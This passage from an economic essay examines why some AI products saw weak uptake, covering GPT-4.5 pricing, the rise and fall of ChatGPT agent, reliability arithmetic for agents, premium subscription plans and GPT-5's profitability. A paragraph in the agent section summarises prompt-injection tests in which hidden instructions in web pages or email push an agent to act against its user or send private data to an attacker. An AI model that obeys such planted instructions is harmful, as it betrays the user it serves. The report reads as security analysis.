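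Across all the models, price and use were almost unrelated. On average, a model 10% cheaper than another was used only about 0.5–0.7% more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at nearly $2 per million tokens, was used more than Gemini 2.0 Flash at 15 cents, while some models that cost less than 6 cents had hardly any users. The researchers take this as a sign that demand is "relatively price-inelastic", meaning that buyers respond little to price.

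Comparing different models does not measure how buyers respond when one model's price changes, so the comparison cannot rule out price as GPT-4.5's problem. Suppose a mediocre model costs $1 per million tokens, an excellent one costs $10, and each handles 100 billion tokens a month. A line drawn through the two points is flat, as if price made no difference. Yet the excellent model might sell twice as much at $5, and the mediocre one would sell almost nothing at $10. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides the customers lost to the higher price. Measuring the effect of price requires changing it while the model stays the same. The researchers say that they did not try to establish cause and effect.

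Use can also affect price. Customers who repeatedly send the same long text get the caching discount, so heavy use lowers the average price the researchers recorded for a model. This would make cheap models look more popular than their list prices alone would, and nobody knows how far it offsets the effect of quality.

If a 10% price cut raised use by 0.5–0.7%, cutting GPT-4.5's price to 1/32 of its original level, about the price of GPT-4.1, would have raised its use by only a fifth to a quarter and reduced revenue to about 4% of what it was. At the rate Demirer and colleagues found among sellers of the same open-source model, the same cut would have multiplied use by about 45 and raised revenue by around 40%. Neither rate is a sensible basis for forecasting GPT-4.5's use. The first doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality, and the second partly reflects customers switching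 between sellers of an identical product. The rates also come from much smaller price differences, or from different models altogether. A forecaster who relied on either one could be wrong about use by a factor of more than 30.

The most expensive models in the study had very low use. Customers paid about $34 per million tokens for GPT-4, by then an old model, and $35 for GPT-5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled about 2,000 times as many tokens as GPT-4 and brought in roughly 125 times as much money. The researchers don't discuss GPT-4.5, but the example call cost about $82 per million tokens, more than twice what customers paid for GPT-4 or GPT-5 Pro. Low use would have been normal at that price. GPT-5 Pro had been on sale for less than two months when the data ended, so the data may understate its eventual use.

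The researchers also tracked how long people kept using each model. They grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted those who were active in later months, even if they had been away in between. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. The researchers, who compare this to Cinderella's slipper, think such a group forms when a new model is the first to do some valuable job, and its users then build their software around it and have little reason to leave.

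User retention would be a useful test of whether GPT-4.5 offered something new, since a small group of loyal users could reveal an advance that total sales would miss. The developers who protested sound like such a group, but OpenAI withdrew the model from the API before anyone could have used it there for five months. The study also gives the theory too little support, because the researchers could not see which jobs the loyal users were doing and inferred from the retention curves that those jobs had previously been impossible. A model could also be widely used despite weak retention. No group of Gemini 2.0 Flash users stayed for long, yet the model handled about two thirds as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

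### A cheap model that doubled use

OpenAI had seen the opposite result a few months earlier. In July 2024 it released GPT-4o mini, a small model that was better and cheaper than its predecessor. The following month, OpenAI said that use of its API had doubled since the release. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, asked whether this had happened in about five weeks, and Olivier Godement, who ran the API's product team, confirmed that it had. The figure referred to the number of tokens.

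This is better evidence that price matters than the flat line on OpenRouter, because it shows a large change soon after a particular event. GPT-4o mini made it affordable to run a model on every incoming email or product review, which few companies would do at 90 cents a time. It is still not a clean test, because OpenAI improved the model and lowered the price at the same time, and API use was already growing. Revenue may also have grown much less than use. If the number of tokens doubled but the extra ones sold for a tenth of the previous average price, OpenAI's API revenue would have risen by only 10%.

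GPT-4o mini had greater uptake than GPT-4.5, even though it could not do everything GPT-4o could and GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at most things. OpenAI was willing to supply the small model in very large quantities but not the large one, so the difference in uptake reflects the cost of running each model as well as customers' reaction to its price.

### How far price explains the outcome

For a task that GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 did equally well, price is enough to explain why a developer would choose GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.5 cost 32 times as much. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT*, "tie goes to the cheaper model." Price also explains why someone might refuse a slightly better result, since most API calls are worth too little to justify another 87 cents.

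It is less clear what would have happened at a lower price. If price was the main obstacle, use should have been much higher wherever GPT-4.5 was available at no extra charge. ChatGPT nearly met that condition in the spring of 2025, when Plus subscribers could choose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o for the same monthly fee. If they mostly ignored GPT-4.5 while they still had messages left in their allowance, price could not have been the reason. OpenAI must have the usage figures but has not published them. The figures would still need careful interpretation, because some people would have avoided GPT-4.5 for being slower than GPT-4o or not working with ChatGPT's voice mode, rather than for the quality of its answers.

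Price and capability are also harder to separate than the list of six explanations implies. A model is expensive partly because its makers needed a lot of computing power to reach a given level of ability. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, told Axios that o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, and concluded that more pre-training was not the best use of computing power at that point. On this view, GPT-4.5's high price reflected a technical limitation of pre-training rather than of AI in general. OpenAI was already selling o1 and o3-mini, which used a better method for difficult problems, alongside GPT-4.5, so the model's short life is weak evidence that AI progress was stalling.

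The price of a given level of ability can also fall quickly. Summarizing the 30,000-word report from the earlier example would have cost $3.30 with GPT-4.5, but it costs 50 cents with GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model that OpenAI was selling less than two years later.

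## Testing whether reliability was the obstacle: Operator and ChatGPT agent

At its peak, four million paying subscribers used ChatGPT agent each week, but within months fewer than one million did. Price is a poor explanation for the decline, because OpenAI added the agent to subscriptions that people already had. Unreliability is the obvious possible explanation. The product grew out of Operator, which often made mistakes, and a botched booking is usually harder to fix than a poor answer in a chat window.

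### How a computer-use agent works

Many websites and desktop programs have no API for other software to use, so a computer-use agent works them with the same screen, mouse and keyboard controls as a person. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator, which works in a loop:

1. The system takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input, next to the user's instruction and the earlier screenshots.
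2. The model reasons in text about what is on the screen and what to do next.
3. The model chooses an action, such as clicking on a particular spot, scrolling, or typing a word.
4. The system carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model decides that the task is finished or that it needs the user.

Booking a restaurant table might take 30 rounds, from closing the cookie notice to choosing the date, the time and the number of guests.

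An agent can make errors at every stage of a task. In one test in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator reached the right page of a genetics database in all ten attempts but never correctly reported the first 60 letters of a virus's DNA. It had the same trouble with other random-looking strings because it almost always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. It also used trial and error on unfamiliar websites and was clumsy at editing text.

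The loop is also slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that these agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. Most of the delay came from the model's planning and reflection, and late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones.

### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview, available only to US subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it could fill in forms and order groceries, but was supposed to hand control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. It also asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and declined banking transactions. OpenAI warned that it struggled with slideshows and calendars.

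OpenAI published these scores for Operator's model:

| Test | Operator's model | Best earlier agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a whole computer (OSWorld) | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| Tasks on imitation websites (WebArena) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| Mostly simple tasks on live websites (WebVoyager) | 87.0% | 87.0% | not given |

The model made its largest advance on OSWorld, but it still failed more than 60% of the tasks. On the two browser tests, it beat or matched agents built specifically for the web, even though it worked only from what was on the screen.

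Few people had access to Operator, so its uptake is weak evidence. ChatGPT agent, which replaced it on 17 July 2025, is a much better test. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes it as combining Operator with deep research, a ChatGPT tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. The agent could also run code and edit spreadsheets. OpenAI offered it on the Pro, Plus and Team plans, with 400 messages a month for Pro subscribers and 40 for the others, who could buy more. Enterprise and Edu customers got it by 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

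ChatGPT agent scored 45.5% on a test of editing real spreadsheets, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people.

### A quick rise and a quick fall

The usage figures come from The Information, which attributed them to a person with knowledge of the project. ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around the time of its launch, about 11% of the 35 million people who were then paying for ChatGPT and using it each week. A few months later, the number of users had fallen below one million, less than 3% of the same 35 million. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

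ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users at the time, so four million was about 0.6% of them. OpenAI's internal goal was for 10% of weekly users, or 68 million people, to use the agent. That was nearly twice the number of paying subscribers, so the agent could not have met the goal while OpenAI restricted it to paid plans. Either OpenAI had planned to offer it much more widely, or the goal referred to paying users, in which case the agent met it briefly and then fell far below it.

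The fall of more than 75% is therefore better evidence of weak uptake than the missed goal, because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI hoped for. Message limits don't explain the fall. Forty messages a month is enough to use the agent every week, and someone who ran out would still count as a user in the weeks before.

The weekly count understates the use of a product that people need only occasionally. If four million people try an agent in its launch week and then use it once a month to book a trip, the weekly count drops to about one million even though nobody has given up on it. This may explain some of the fall, but a product that people use once a month is still far from the worker that OpenAI had promised. Altman had predicted that agents would "materially change the output of companies" in 2025.

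### When an unreliable agent is worth using

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *s*, any wrong step ruins the task, and the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Then for a task of *n* steps:

chance of completing the task = *s*ⁿ

An agent that gets 98% of steps right completes a 30-step task 55% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 97% of the time.

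Whether 55% is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to the user, a failed one costs $20 to put right, and checking the result costs $2 of the user's time in either case. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average gain per task in dollars is:

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) − 2 = 30*p* − 22

This is positive only when *p* is above 22/30, or about 73%. More generally, if success is worth *V*, failure costs *L* and checking costs *C*, the agent is worth using when:

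*p* > (*L* + *C*) ÷ (*V* + *L*)

| Success per step | Success over 30 steps | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | −$5.64 |
| 99% | 74% | +$0.19 |
| 99.9% | 97% | +$7.11 |

Raising an agent's reliability by one percentage point per step can turn a loss of more than $5 a task for its user into roughly breaking even. If many users have similar costs, developers could improve an agent steadily for a year and gain few regular users, then gain many with the next small improvement.

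The cost of checking matters as much as the success rate. If checking costs $10, as much as the task is worth, the agent must succeed 100% of the time just to break even. This was a serious problem for Operator because OpenAI relied mainly on users to guard against mistakes. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests, the model made 13 errors that caused trouble. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The count excludes errors that caused no trouble, so the share of tasks the agent failed to complete may have been higher.

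OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm important actions reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In the formula, confirmations lower the cost of failure, *L*, and raise the cost of checking, *C*. If *L* fell from $20 to $5 and *C* rose from $2 to $4, the threshold would fall from 73% to 60%, so confirmations can be well worth having. But on sensitive sites such as email, Operator also had a "watch mode" that paused whenever the user stopped paying attention. Because the agent was slow, a user who had to watch it sort their inbox might save no time over doing it themselves.

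### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Real steps are not independent. An agent that clicks on the wrong date can often see the mistake in the next screenshot and go back, in which case the simple formula underestimates the agent's reliability. Other errors lead to more errors. OpenAI found that when Operator made a mistake while editing code, it sometimes spent the rest of its time trying to fix the damage.

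Failures also cluster by website and by wording. OpenAI published results for eight requests that it chose to illustrate the model's strengths and weaknesses, with ten attempts at each:

| Request | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Look up bears on the Britannica site | 10 |
| Make a shopping list in Todoist | 10 |
| Build a 1990s playlist on Spotify | 10 |
| Find a soda deal at Target | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with detailed hints | 8 |
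| Format text in an online editor | 4 |
| Find a London concert hall, without the hints | 3 |
| Find a house in Seattle on Redfin | 3 |

The overall success rate was 71%, just under the threshold in the example. If every attempt had a 71% chance of success, it would be very unlikely for three requests to get perfect scores and two to score three. A user who knew which requests worked could stick to the top five, which succeeded 94% of the time, and gain about $6 a task. A newcomer who tried all eight would lose money on average.

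Clustering therefore helps experienced users and hurts new ones. The two concert hall requests asked for the same thing, but the more successful one spelled out the hours and suggested looking at the site's filters. Few people would guess that these details mattered, and someone whose first request failed seven times in ten had little reason to look for the ones that always worked.

### Other explanations for the fall

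The Information's source gave a different explanation, that people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know the agent existed, and calls its name confusing because other parts of ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code. OpenAI had seen signs of confusion earlier. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it said many Operator requests were better suited to deep research.

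Confusion can explain why 89% of paying users didn't use the agent even at its peak. It explains the fall in use less convincingly, because the people who left had already found the agent and tried it. Some of them were probably just curious and would have left even if it had worked perfectly. Others may have had a task in mind and given up when the agent failed at it. Data on whether people whose first task succeeded were more likely to return would help separate these groups.

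The Decoder also mentions speed, reliability and security problems. Slowness is a serious drawback mainly when the user has to wait to approve each important action. Someone who can do something else in the meantime will hardly mind if an agent takes 20 minutes over a three-minute errand. A more reliable agent would need less supervision, so its users would mind the delay less.

The main security worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make an agent act against its user. In one OpenAI test, Operator's final model fell for 23% of 31 attacks, compared with 62% without protection, although OpenAI judged only one of the successful attacks truly concerning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new agent resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it to the attacker. The last version of Operator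 had resisted 75%. These tests left out the separate monitoring systems and user confirmations, so real attacks would have succeeded less often.

A cautious person might well refuse to connect such a system to their email. But that worry, like confusion, would mostly stop people from starting, and it is unlikely to have driven away three million people who had already tried the agent unless something had gone wrong for them. OpenAI's precautions probably drove away more users than the danger did, because requiring supervision on sensitive sites and switching off ChatGPT's memory for the agent made the product less convenient for everyone.

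A change to Operator's model could have tested the reliability explanation fairly cleanly. In a system card addendum, OpenAI (2025) announced on 23 May that it was replacing the GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model. The product and its basic safeguards stayed the same, and the API version kept the old model, so it could serve as a comparison. If unreliability was driving people away and the o3 version was more reliable, Operator's users should have returned more often in June. OpenAI's usage records would show whether they did.

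### The 2026 reversal

A few months after the reports of ChatGPT agent's failure, use of OpenAI's other agents began to grow very quickly. People can use Codex to write software, analyze data and write documents. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, does longer office tasks across a user's apps and files.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
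| Mid-March | about 2 million | Codex |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex |
| End of May | 5 million | Codex |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | more than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The March and April figures come from Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026) and Vaughan's *Codex CLI 3 Million Users* (2026). The May and July figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and the September figure comes from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

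All of these numbers come from OpenAI and include non-paying users. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 pointed out in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that the July announcements didn't define an active user. Someone who opened ChatGPT Work once out of curiosity may count, as such people did in ChatGPT agent's peak.

The July figure of ten million was only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered more than 900 million by then, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. That was not quite double ChatGPT agent's 0.6%. The important difference is that ChatGPT agent had lost most of its weekly users within months, whereas Codex had been growing since the start of the year.

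### How much better the agents had become

Agents became much better at using computers over the same period, but the improvement is hard to measure because the main test changed. In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers rebuilt the test as OSWorld-Verified and fixed more than 300 faults in its tasks, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Fixing a faulty task can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed, so Operator's 38.1% on the old version isn't directly comparable with later scores.

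| Date | Model | OSWorld-Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | An Anthropic model | 62.9% |
| February 2026 | A mid-priced Anthropic model | 72.1% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The last score is from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and the others are from gentic.news. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the failure rate fell from 37% to 14%. If each task took 30 independent steps, success per step would have risen from about 98.5% to 99.5%, or about a third as many errors. Better models account for only part of this improvement. Another Anthropic model scored 82.8%, according to gentic.news, after a fix to its screen-zoom tool and an increase in how much it could write per turn.

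In the earlier example, a user would lose about $3 a task at 62.9% and gain almost $4 at 86.0%. The best scores passed that example's 73% threshold in the first half of 2026, when Codex was growing quickly. That timing fits the reliability explanation, but the threshold comes from invented costs and would differ for a user with different costs. The comparison with people is also weak. OpenAI was already quoting the human score of 72.4% six months before the test was rebuilt, so that score comes from the old, faultier version.

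Speed improved much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor test, and took about 75 minutes per task. ChatGPT Work ran on GPT-5.6 when its use rose sharply. Millions of people evidently accepted a slow agent once they could leave it to work unattended, which is evidence that slowness was not the main reason ChatGPT agent failed.

### What the reversal can and cannot show

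The growth in 2026 is not strong evidence that unreliability had held ChatGPT agent back, because almost everything else changed along with the model's reliability.

On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app, as 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Use of its agents rose 2.5 times within a week. In the days after the release, OpenAI also temporarily lifted one of its usage limits for most paying subscribers and repeatedly reset the others, so subscribers could use the agents more without paying more. The better model may have caused most of the surge, or people may have noticed a new button in an app they already used. GPT-5.6 also cannot explain the growth from two million users to five million, which happened before its release.

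Codex also had a different audience. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers, as distinct from developers, made up about 20% of Codex's five million users in early June. That is roughly one million people, about as many as ChatGPT agent had left after its fall. Most of Codex's growth by then had come from programmers, and OpenAI had not clearly won back the office workers and ordinary subscribers for whom it had built ChatGPT agent.

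Programmers are also unusually well placed to use an unreliable agent. They can run automatic tests on its code and discard what doesn't work, so checking takes little effort and failures do little harm. If checking costs 50 cents and a failure $3, while success is still worth $10, the reliability threshold falls from 73% to 27%. Codex could therefore have succeeded where ChatGPT agent failed even if both were equally reliable. Codex also does much of its work directly in files and code rather than by clicking buttons on a screen, so OSWorld scores are an imperfect guide to its reliability.

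Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured Codex use over 28 days in the spring of 2026. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used it, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. The economists, who worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, argue that if adoption depended only on the model's capability, it would be similar wherever the same model was available. They conclude that adoption also depends on context, including access to the right files, workers' skills and procedures for reviewing the results.

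The comparison rules out an explanation based on the model alone, but it doesn't rule out reliability, because a model can be reliable at one group's work and unreliable at another's. OpenAI's engineers mostly ask for code that they know how to check, while a subscriber at home might ask for help finding a house in Seattle. The difference between the groups could come from slow integration or from the kinds of tasks they have, and usage shares alone are not enough to tell which.

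The reversal is strong evidence against the idea that people had no use for general-purpose agents. The Decoder had interpreted OpenAI's turn towards specialized agents, such as one for shopping, as an admission that AI models were not yet good at generalizing. Within months, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT Work, a general agent with a computer-use feature, to a rapidly growing audience. Even so, Codex and ChatGPT Work had 35 million weekly users in September, only about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's goal for ChatGPT agent had been 10%, so its successors would also have failed by that standard.

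## Expensive subscription tiers: few buyers, heavy use

The first people to try Operator were subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the $200-a-month plan that OpenAI had launched seven weeks earlier. Pro is a strange example of weak uptake. Fewer than one in a hundred of ChatGPT's paying customers bought it, but they used it so heavily that OpenAI was losing money on them, a loss Altman disclosed a month after the plan's launch.

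### Subscribers, revenue and profit

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro on 5 December 2024 with unlimited access to its most powerful models, including an expanded version of o1 (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). In early January, Altman called it an "insane thing" that the plan was losing money, saying "people use it much more than we expected", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. When someone asked whether the losses had been planned all along to make the service look good, he replied that he had personally chosen the price "and thought we would make some money", according to ITPro's *'People use it much more than we expected'*.

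Altman was talking about the profit on each subscriber. There are also rough figures from outside the company on how many people subscribe and how much they pay in total. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025*, which uses transaction data, puts Pro at 0.7% of OpenAI's paying customers but 5.8% of its consumer sales on 1 January 2025. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 0.7% of customers paying $200 would bring in 6.6% of sales if everyone else paid $20.

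A second estimate, from The Information, puts ChatGPT Pro's revenue in early 2025 at $25 million a month or more. The Information considered this figure conservative, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Pro generates at least $25 million per month for OpenAI*. At $200 a month each, that means at least 125,000 subscribers. AIN's *OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT grew 30% in three months* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 20 million paying subscribers by the end of March, and that they brought in about $415 million a month, not counting Pro or enterprise plans. Pro would then have had about 0.6% of the subscribers and 5.7% of the revenue, close to Earnest's figures.

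Later figures give only an upper limit on the number of Pro subscribers. According to The Information, OpenAI forecast at the start of 2026 that it would have 122 million consumer subscribers that year, and that the number on Pro would double but stay below 1% of the total. The forecast implies at most 1.2 million Pro subscribers in 2026 and at most about 610,000 in 2025. The 2025 subscribers would have paid at most $122 million a month.

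That could still be a lot of money compared with OpenAI's other plans. The same forecast had ChatGPT Plus falling from 44 million subscribers to about 9 million as people moved to the cheaper Go plan, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026). Nine million people paying $20 a month bring in $180 million, as would 900,000 people paying $200, so a plan with 0.7% of the subscribers could earn as much as one with 7%. OpenAI has not published the real numbers, and the forecast predates a $100 version of Pro, which lowers the average price Pro subscribers pay.

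### How a flat fee selects the heaviest users

Altman's surprise is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and that unlimited use is worth twice as much to each of them as it costs the company to provide:

| Type of user | Number | Monthly cost to serve | Monthly worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900 | $5 | $10 |
| Regular | 80 | $50 | $100 |
| Heavy | 15 | $150 | $300 |
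| Very heavy | 5 | $600 | $1,200 |

An unlimited plan at $200 a month loses money, even though the average user costs only $13.75 a month to serve, because only the 20 people in the bottom two rows will buy it. Together they pay $4,000 a month for $10,500 worth of use, which costs the company $5,250 to provide, so it loses $1,250 a month.

Raising the price doesn't necessarily help. At $500, the 15 heavy users leave, because the plan is worth only $300 to them. The five who stay pay $2,500 and cost $3,000, so the company still loses $500 and has a quarter of the customers. A limit on use works better here. If the company keeps the price at $200 and cuts people off once they have cost it $250, all 20 still subscribe, the total cost falls to $3,500, and the company makes $500.

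Besides attracting heavy users, a flat fee encourages them to use even more, which the example leaves out. People who pay per token have a reason to stop when the next answer isn't worth the money, but those who have already paid for unlimited use don't. Altman's post doesn't separate these effects. To do that, OpenAI would need to know how much its Pro subscribers had used ChatGPT before they upgraded. Charging by use would address both effects, and Altman said at the time that OpenAI might do so.

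### The shortage of September 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was selling Pro with usage allowances for its agents. On 9 April it added a $100 plan with five times as much Codex use as Plus, to compete with Anthropic's Claude Max plan, which was the same price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026). The $200 plan gave 20 times as much use as Plus for ten times the price, a 50% discount per unit of use.

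In September, a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, though existing subscribers kept their accounts. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, the company's head of product, said this plan put the most strain on its systems and that he had never seen demand like it. Few companies turn away customers who want to pay $2,400 a year, so the pause is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardly anyone wanted a premium plan. But it doesn't show that many people did, since a small number of very heavy users can also use up a data centre's capacity.

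On 29 September OpenAI launched a $500 plan with its fastest service and announced that it would halve the agent allowance on the $200 plan from 30 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*. The cut would have removed the volume discount. But by November OpenAI had cancelled it, reopened the plan to new subscribers and doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The table shows what subscribers paid for each amount of agent use equal to a Plus allowance, assuming that the $100 plan had stayed at five times Plus until the increase:

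| Plan | Early September | Planned for 30 October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus ($20) | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Pro 100 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Pro 200 | $10 | $20 | $10 |

OpenAI didn't explain the reversal. It may have found more chips, seen demand ease, or worried about losing its heaviest users to a competitor. It was again charging its heaviest individual customers half as much per unit of use as Plus subscribers. It also sells faster service on the $500 plan, where the fastest setting, Ultrafast, uses up a subscriber's allowance eight times as quickly as the standard one.

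### Premium plans at other companies

Google charged $250 a month for AI Ultra in early 2026, and the search company Perplexity charged $200 for its Max plan, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers*. xAI launched SuperGrok Heavy at $300 a month in July 2025. There are no public subscriber or revenue figures for any of these plans, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's experience was typical. Google's plan would be hard to judge even with figures, because some subscribers may want its 30 terabytes of storage more than the AI.

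There are no public figures for Claude Max either. According to its accounts, Anthropic earned about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $540 million a month, excluding consumption-based fees from businesses. That total includes the cheaper Claude subscriptions, so Claude Max must have earned less, possibly much less. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes wanted to know how many people consistently pay Anthropic the same amount, and complained that the available numbers were "all over the place".

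### o1-pro and the $20,000 agent

Developers could also buy o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power, by the token through the API. It costs $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, so a call with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $2.10, more than twice as much as with GPT-4.5. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the price rises to $5.10.

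At that rate, $200 buys 39 calls, so a Pro subscriber who asked the model two such questions a day would use up the monthly fee in about 20 days. The API price is not what the calls cost OpenAI, so this doesn't prove that the subscriber was unprofitable, but it makes Altman's complaint easy to believe. OpenAI has never said how much o1-pro earned on the API.

In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was planning to sell specialized agents for $2,000 a month for an assistant to well-paid office workers, $10,000 for a software developer, and $20,000 for a PhD-level researcher. By November 2026, none of these prices had appeared on OpenAI's list of plans for individuals. The most expensive plan cost $500, and subscribers who used up their allowance could buy credits for more work.

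Some people nevertheless use AI on the scale that those prices implied. According to ITPro, OpenAI's researchers used about $600 worth of tokens a day in 2026, and a few used more than $7,000. Over 20 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,000 a month. The researchers don't pay for their tokens, so this is weak evidence of what a customer would spend. It does suggest that expensive agents came into use through heavy token consumption, without being sold at a fixed monthly price.

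Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Even the cheapest of the three reported agents would have cost at least 26 times as much.

### Whether GPT-5 repaid its development cost

Pro was a popular plan that lost money on its subscribers. A whole generation of models can be popular and lose money too, because the company has to pay for research before it sells anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that this makes AI companies look less healthy than they are. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes his example, in which each model costs ten times as much as the last and earns back twice its cost in the following year:

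| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In the example, every model that has gone on sale makes a profit, but the company's losses grow each year. Dubach objects that the example holds only if customers pay enough for each improvement to keep the return at double the cost, and if rivals with free models don't catch up first.

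Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the idea on GPT-5 for Epoch AI. On 6 March 2026, they raised their estimate of the cost of running the models and lowered their estimate of the cost of marketing. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so they counted all its revenue from 7 August to 11 December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship. Monthly revenue rose from about $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December, which gives roughly $6 billion for the period.

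Sevilla and colleagues estimated that running the models cost about $4 billion, by assigning OpenAI's reported computing costs for the whole year in proportion to revenue. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or around 30% of revenue, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. Staff, marketing and offices used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, which probably left it with a loss.

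Those costs exclude research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, about $5 billion of it in the four months between the release of o3 in April and the release of GPT-5. They consider the $5 billion a cautious estimate of what GPT-5 cost to develop, since work on it began before April. Four months of gross profit covered only $2 billion of that. At the same monthly rate, GPT-5 would have needed to remain the flagship for about ten months to recover the full amount, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Including GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, up to February 2026 raises the gross profit to about $4 billion and the development cost to more than $7 billion.

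Sevilla and colleagues raise a good objection to this themselves. Some of the research behind GPT-5 will also have helped OpenAI build later models, so only part of its cost should count against GPT-5. But GPT-5 also benefited from earlier research, such as the work on o1, so part of that cost should count too. Suppose half of the research in any four months serves the next model and half serves the one after. GPT-5's share would be $2.5 billion of the $5 billion, plus half of what OpenAI spent in the previous four months. That earlier spending was about $3.8 billion if research spending was growing 2.3-fold a year, as Sevilla and colleagues assume. The total is $4.4 billion, still more than twice the gross profit. The objection gets stronger if research stays useful for years, because OpenAI's older research cost so much less.

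GPT-5's failure to repay its cost does not show weak uptake, since ChatGPT had close to 900 million weekly users by December 2025. OpenAI spent 40–50% of its budget for running models on free users. Serving paying users cost it about $4.5 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.1 billion, so the average paying user was comfortably profitable to serve even if some Pro subscribers were not.

The results of one model in 2025 also don't settle whether the business can be profitable. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes some costs, had turned positive by the second quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar. Mowshowitz cites a margin of 11% for the third quarter.

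### What a few high payers reveal about capability

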